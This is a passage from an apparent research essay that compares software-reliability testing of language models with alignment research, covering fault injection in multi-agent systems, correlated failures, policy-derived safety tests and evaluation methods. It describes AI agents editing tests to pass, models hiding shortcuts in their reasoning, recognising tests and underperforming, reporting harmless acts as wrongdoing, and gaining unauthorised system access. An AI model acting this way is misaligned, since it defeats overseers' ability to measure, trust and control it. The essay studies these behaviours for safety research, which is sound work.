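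Lyu is a co-author of one test of the idea. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, sabotaged one agent in each of six multi-agent systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or inserted errors directly into its messages. The size of the damage depended on how the team was organised:

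| Structure | How the agents communicate | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent directs or judges others who discuss the task | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents discuss the task as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The researchers think the hierarchy did best because its top agent sees several answers to the same problem and can reject a bad one. In a chain, no agent has a second answer to compare. The drop also depended on the task, and was 22.6% for writing code but only 4.7% for translation.

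The researchers then tried instructing every agent to challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. Applied together to the two more vulnerable systems, these defences recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

These results are encouraging for fault tolerance, although only two systems represented each structure. One linear and one flat system did only the coding task, where errors reduced performance most, which may exaggerate the advantage of the hierarchy. The larger limitation is that the researchers made only one agent faulty at a time, which is the easiest case for redundancy. They did not test the harder case, in which all the agents make the same mistake.

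Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, looked for such shared mistakes in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals show a missile threat. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

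But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. With independent failures, the chance of that happening anywhere in the million tests would have been less than one in a billion, even at the highest failure rates that fit the reported figures. Knight and Leveson had suspected that failures would coincide because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which was also Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

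A small overlap in failures can make a majority vote wrong several times as often. In the earlier example, three versions each fail on 1% of inputs. If a tenth of each version's failures come from a cause that all three share, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.12% of inputs, roughly four times as many as with full independence.

Language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. But these versions are not necessarily independent. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) that even agents built on different models usually share a prompt, a source of evidence and much of their training data.

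They had three models read official web pages and list the hazard warnings for nine chemicals, then took a majority vote on each warning. They estimated the following ranges for the chance of a wrong list, assuming that 80% of the chemicals in use have more than one warning:

| System | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9–37.7% |
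| Majority vote, predicted from the three models | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, as observed | 1.2–5.0% |

Voting corrected 36 of the 37 mistakes that single models made. It protected well against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one, so a developer who knew which model was best might do as well using it alone. The vote-counting step can also fail. If it failed 5% of the time, the predicted range would rise to 8.3–10.8%, which would remove most of the advantage over Gemini.

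The two weaker models never failed on the same run, although about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. This is only weak evidence against shared failures, because all of Gemini's mistakes came from one chemical. The models made 267 usable attempts, but these covered only nine chemicals, so Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size between 9 and 267.

Redundancy therefore helps most against faults that affect one component, and the study Lyu co-authored shows that good organisation can limit the damage from those faults. It helps much less against an input that fools every model, which is what an attacker would look for. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at very low failure rates, so developers cannot simply multiply the models' failure rates to get a very low combined rate. Developers would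 have to test the combined system on its own operational profile, where the 3/n bound applies again.

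## How the approach compares with alignment research

Alignment research tries to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Lyu's group shares the interest in behaviour but differs mostly on goals, since an alignment researcher may still worry about the goals of a model that has passed every test.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, raised that worry at a United Nations forum in September 2026. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio sees serious risk when a system has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue that goal, and is in an environment that lets it act. Bengio accepts that cybersecurity and human monitoring are necessary, but a capable system could get around them, for example by persuading a person to help it.

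The two approaches differ on four points:

| | Lyu's group | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | An incorrect, toxic, biased or unstable output | A goal or tendency that leads to bad behaviour, perhaps only in some situations |
| Where the standard comes from | A minimum that most people accept, metamorphic relations and annotators' labels | What developers or users intend, which is hard to write down in full |
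| Evidence sought | Failures counted on generated tests | Failures, plus signs of why the model acted as it did |
| Remedy | Retraining on failed tests, or a better prompt | Training that gives the model the intended goals, or limits on its autonomy |

A misaligned goal would be one kind of fault in Lyu's sense, so the two views are compatible in principle. The group's tests, however, find failures but don't identify the faults that cause them. An engineer can usually trace a crash to a line of code, but nobody can yet trace most of what a language model writes to a specific cause.

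Bengio's research also fits Lyu's scheme. His nonprofit, LawZero, studies systems that do not act as autonomous agents with their own objectives. This work is closest to fault prevention, the method Lyu's group uses least with language models.

The approaches also overlap in the group's papers. Wang, Tu and colleagues present their "think in English" prompt as a way to extend ChatGPT's safety alignment to other languages. The prompt could work only because OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT, mostly in English, to refuse harmful requests. The reliability test shows where that training has not produced safe behaviour.

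Some engineers use "alignment" to mean the match between a program and its specification. *A survey of safety and trustworthiness of large language models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way and considers four complementary techniques: falsification and evaluation, verification, runtime monitoring, and regulation and ethical use. The tests from Lyu's group are a form of falsification, the search for cases in which a model violates its specification.

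### Reliable but unsafe

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system can meet its specification every time and still cause harm. She defines reliability much as Lyu does, as the probability of meeting specified requirements, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. By these definitions, a chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule while leaking toxins is reliable but unsafe.

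Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, which was normal for that equipment. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their requirements.

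Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flawed requirements, and concludes that making software more reliable does little for safety. Leveson also cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the documented and the necessary requirements, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

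This objection only partly applies to Lyu. He also judges output by what users expect, so a bad answer is still a failure when the written specification does not cover it. However, a chatbot can meet its user's expectations and still harm someone else, for example by giving a burglar accurate advice about a neighbour's alarm. The group's own tests go further than user satisfaction, because XSafety treats help with crime as unsafe.

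Two parts of the objection remain. One is that the tests mostly judge single answers, while accidents like the lander's come from interactions. For example, an AI agent might follow an instruction to delete files that look unused when another program uses them as backups. Both followed their instructions, and testing either one alone would reveal no fault.

The other is incompleteness. Leveson adopts Jaffe's definition, under which requirements are complete if they are enough to distinguish the desired program from any undesired one. The minimum in Wang's thesis is incomplete by this definition, because a chatbot that refuses everything would meet it.

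Alignment researchers add that some intentions are hard to state, so developers train on measurable substitutes. A coding agent rewarded when its program passes the tests may learn to edit the tests. Researchers call this specification gaming. The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers it, along with cheating and overreach.

### Deriving tests from written commitments

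Software engineers can reply that language models do have specifications, in developers' various policies and safety documents. Moshood and colleagues built their framework, LEST, on this idea. It starts from system cards, in which developers describe a model's behaviour, risks and test results. Three researchers reviewed 178 candidate statements from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and accepted 56 as safety claims.

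They judged that prompts could test 29 of the 56 claims. Eighteen of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or evaluation processes that an outsider cannot observe, and six concerned one component in isolation. Prompts from an existing benchmark covered only 17 of the 29 testable claims.

Compliance with a harmful request would count as evidence against nine of those 17 claims. The failures that human reviewers confirmed contradicted six of the nine. This result is less damaging than it sounds because four of the six contradictions rest on a single altered prompt. Those four claims all concern how Claude handles mental health and self-harm.

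It can also be unclear whether a prompt tests a claim. Anthropic said of a benchmark for biased answers that Claude's habit of abstaining "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers tested this claim with requests for racial slurs, which Anthropic may not have had in mind. The annotators agreed only moderately on when refusal was the right standard, scoring 0.457 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

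POLARIS, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, introduce, starts from rules instead of claims. The researchers took 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. A language model splits each policy into single prohibitions, so that "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" becomes two rules. It then writes each rule in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations:

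for all x, y, …: conditions(x, y, …) ⟹ violation of rule R

The software next joins the people, objects and actions in the rules into a graph. It adds links that a language model rates as plausible, such as one between a chemistry lab and precursor chemicals. Random walks through the graph produce scenarios, such as a user who acts as a screenwriter and researches a cyberattack. Another language model turns each scenario into a question.

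Because every question can be traced to a rule, a tester can see which rules have no tests. POLARIS generated 28,660 questions for $70.52, including at least one for every rule. This improves on a hand-picked list of harmful prompts, whose gaps are hard to see.

The evidence that POLARIS finds more failures is weaker. On Mistral-7B, an automatic judge counted 13,722 violations from POLARIS and 2,850 from the most productive fixed benchmark. But Lu and colleagues compare totals instead of rates, and they matched the number of questions only for the automated competitor, so part of the lead may come from asking more questions. A second judge counted 11,045 violations, about a fifth fewer. The six target models are also small and old by the standards of 2026.

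LEST and POLARIS address the complaint that a chatbot has no written specification. They do not resolve Leveson's objection, because a test derived from a document misses whatever the document leaves out. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that POLARIS handles only single questions, not longer conversations or autonomous agents. Company usage policies are mainly rules for users, so they probably contain little about a model that pursues a goal of its own.

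### When a repair hides the problem

Training a model on its visible failures may also make the failures less visible without removing their cause. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. If a developer penalised a model whenever this reasoning mentioned a shortcut, such as editing the tests, the model might stop taking shortcuts or only stop mentioning them. A developer who read only the reasoning could not tell which.

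Retraining on failed tests doesn't have to hide faults in this way. When Lyu's group retrained its toxicity filter, the correction applied to the output itself, and the filter had no written reasoning to censor. It then made fewer errors on new messages.

Retraining still makes progress harder to measure, because test results become weaker evidence once developers train on them. If a chatbot does better on safety tests after training on the ones it failed, it may have lost a harmful tendency or learned what such tests look like.

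Testers can partly separate these explanations by leaving whole categories of test out of the training data. MTTM has eleven kinds of disguise, so researchers could retrain a filter on ten and test it on the eleventh. A good result would show that the repair also works on a kind of disguise the filter wasn't retrained on. A chatbot that passed a similar test could still have a misaligned goal that none of the tests reveals.

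### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n bound assumes that a model responds to a question the same way in testing as in real use. Ordinary software can break this assumption, but usually because someone designed it to. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

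Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and never fails on those. It fails at rate q on everything else, including all real use. Its failure rate in testing is (1 − r)q, and n tests without a failure limit only that product:

(1 − r)q ≤ 3/n, so q ≤ 3/(n(1 − r))

After 10,000 clean tests, q could be as high as 0.0003 if the model recognises no tests and 0.003 if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises every test, the results place no limit on q, however many tests the tester runs. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

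In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92.

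The researchers asked the models directly, so the score does not show how often a model notices a test unprompted or whether it then behaves differently. Newer models may also score higher. But the result makes it unsafe to assume that r is zero.

Automatically generated tests may be especially easy for models to recognise as tests, because odd wording could reveal them. When Moshood and colleagues checked 150 of their altered prompts, only 99 met their standard for how understandable a prompt had to be. Developers have started to examine the problem, and Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

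Metamorphic testing could help detect a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A tester could give the model the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once without, and require the same behaviour both times. A difference would count as a failure even if both answers looked acceptable. The method would miss a model that recognised both versions as tests.

### Where the methods meet

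Alignment researchers now run automated tests that resemble software tests. One tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to explore, and an "auditor" model plays the user and simulates any tools the target model might call. After a multi-turn conversation, a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. In some scenarios, the target model worked at an organisation and came across apparent wrongdoing. Models sometimes tried to report acts that were plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Such a scenario comes close to a metamorphic test, because removing the harm should remove the reason to report it. A second version of Petri, released in January 2026, added measures to make the scenarios harder to recognise as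 tests.

Petri can look for behaviour that single questions miss, since the auditor adapts to each reply. This adaptation also makes its runs harder to repeat exactly. Its oracle is another language model, so it can make the same errors as the automatic judges in the safety tests above.

The reliability approach has the advantage of dealing with harms that occur now, including insults, prejudice and unsafe advice. Researchers can measure these harms without first settling whether a model has goals. The approach also needs no access to a model's internals, so outsiders can test commercial filters and chatbots.

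The results are also fairly repeatable if the tester publishes the prompts and states the set-up. Moshood and colleagues reran every altered prompt that had apparently led a model to comply. In four further runs, their automatic judges again labelled about 80% of the replies as compliant. The rest changed, so a single run is not enough.

Governments are asking for similar tools. At the UN forum where Bengio spoke, a group that began with 22 countries, led by Norway and Finland, called for mandatory testing and shared incident reporting. Reliability engineers have long recorded failures through such reports. Haoliang Xu, a senior UN official, cited reports of AI agents that had gained unauthorised access to computer systems, and wanted someone held responsible. A reliability engineer would count such a break-in as a failure, and it could also be evidence of the goals that concern Bengio.

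Emmanuel Candès, a Stanford professor who shared the Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences, said in November 2026 that making AI systems safe is a mathematical challenge, not a software one (陳, *史丹福教授：AI安全是數學挑戰*, 2026). The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman also calls for more mathematics to make the understanding of AI precise and rigorous, in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026).

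The contrast with Lyu's field is smaller than Candès's remark suggests, because software reliability is a branch of applied probability. Candès has also worked on conformal prediction, a statistical method that attaches a guaranteed error rate to a model's predictions. In its standard form, the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate it. Reliability estimates based on an operational profile have the same weakness.
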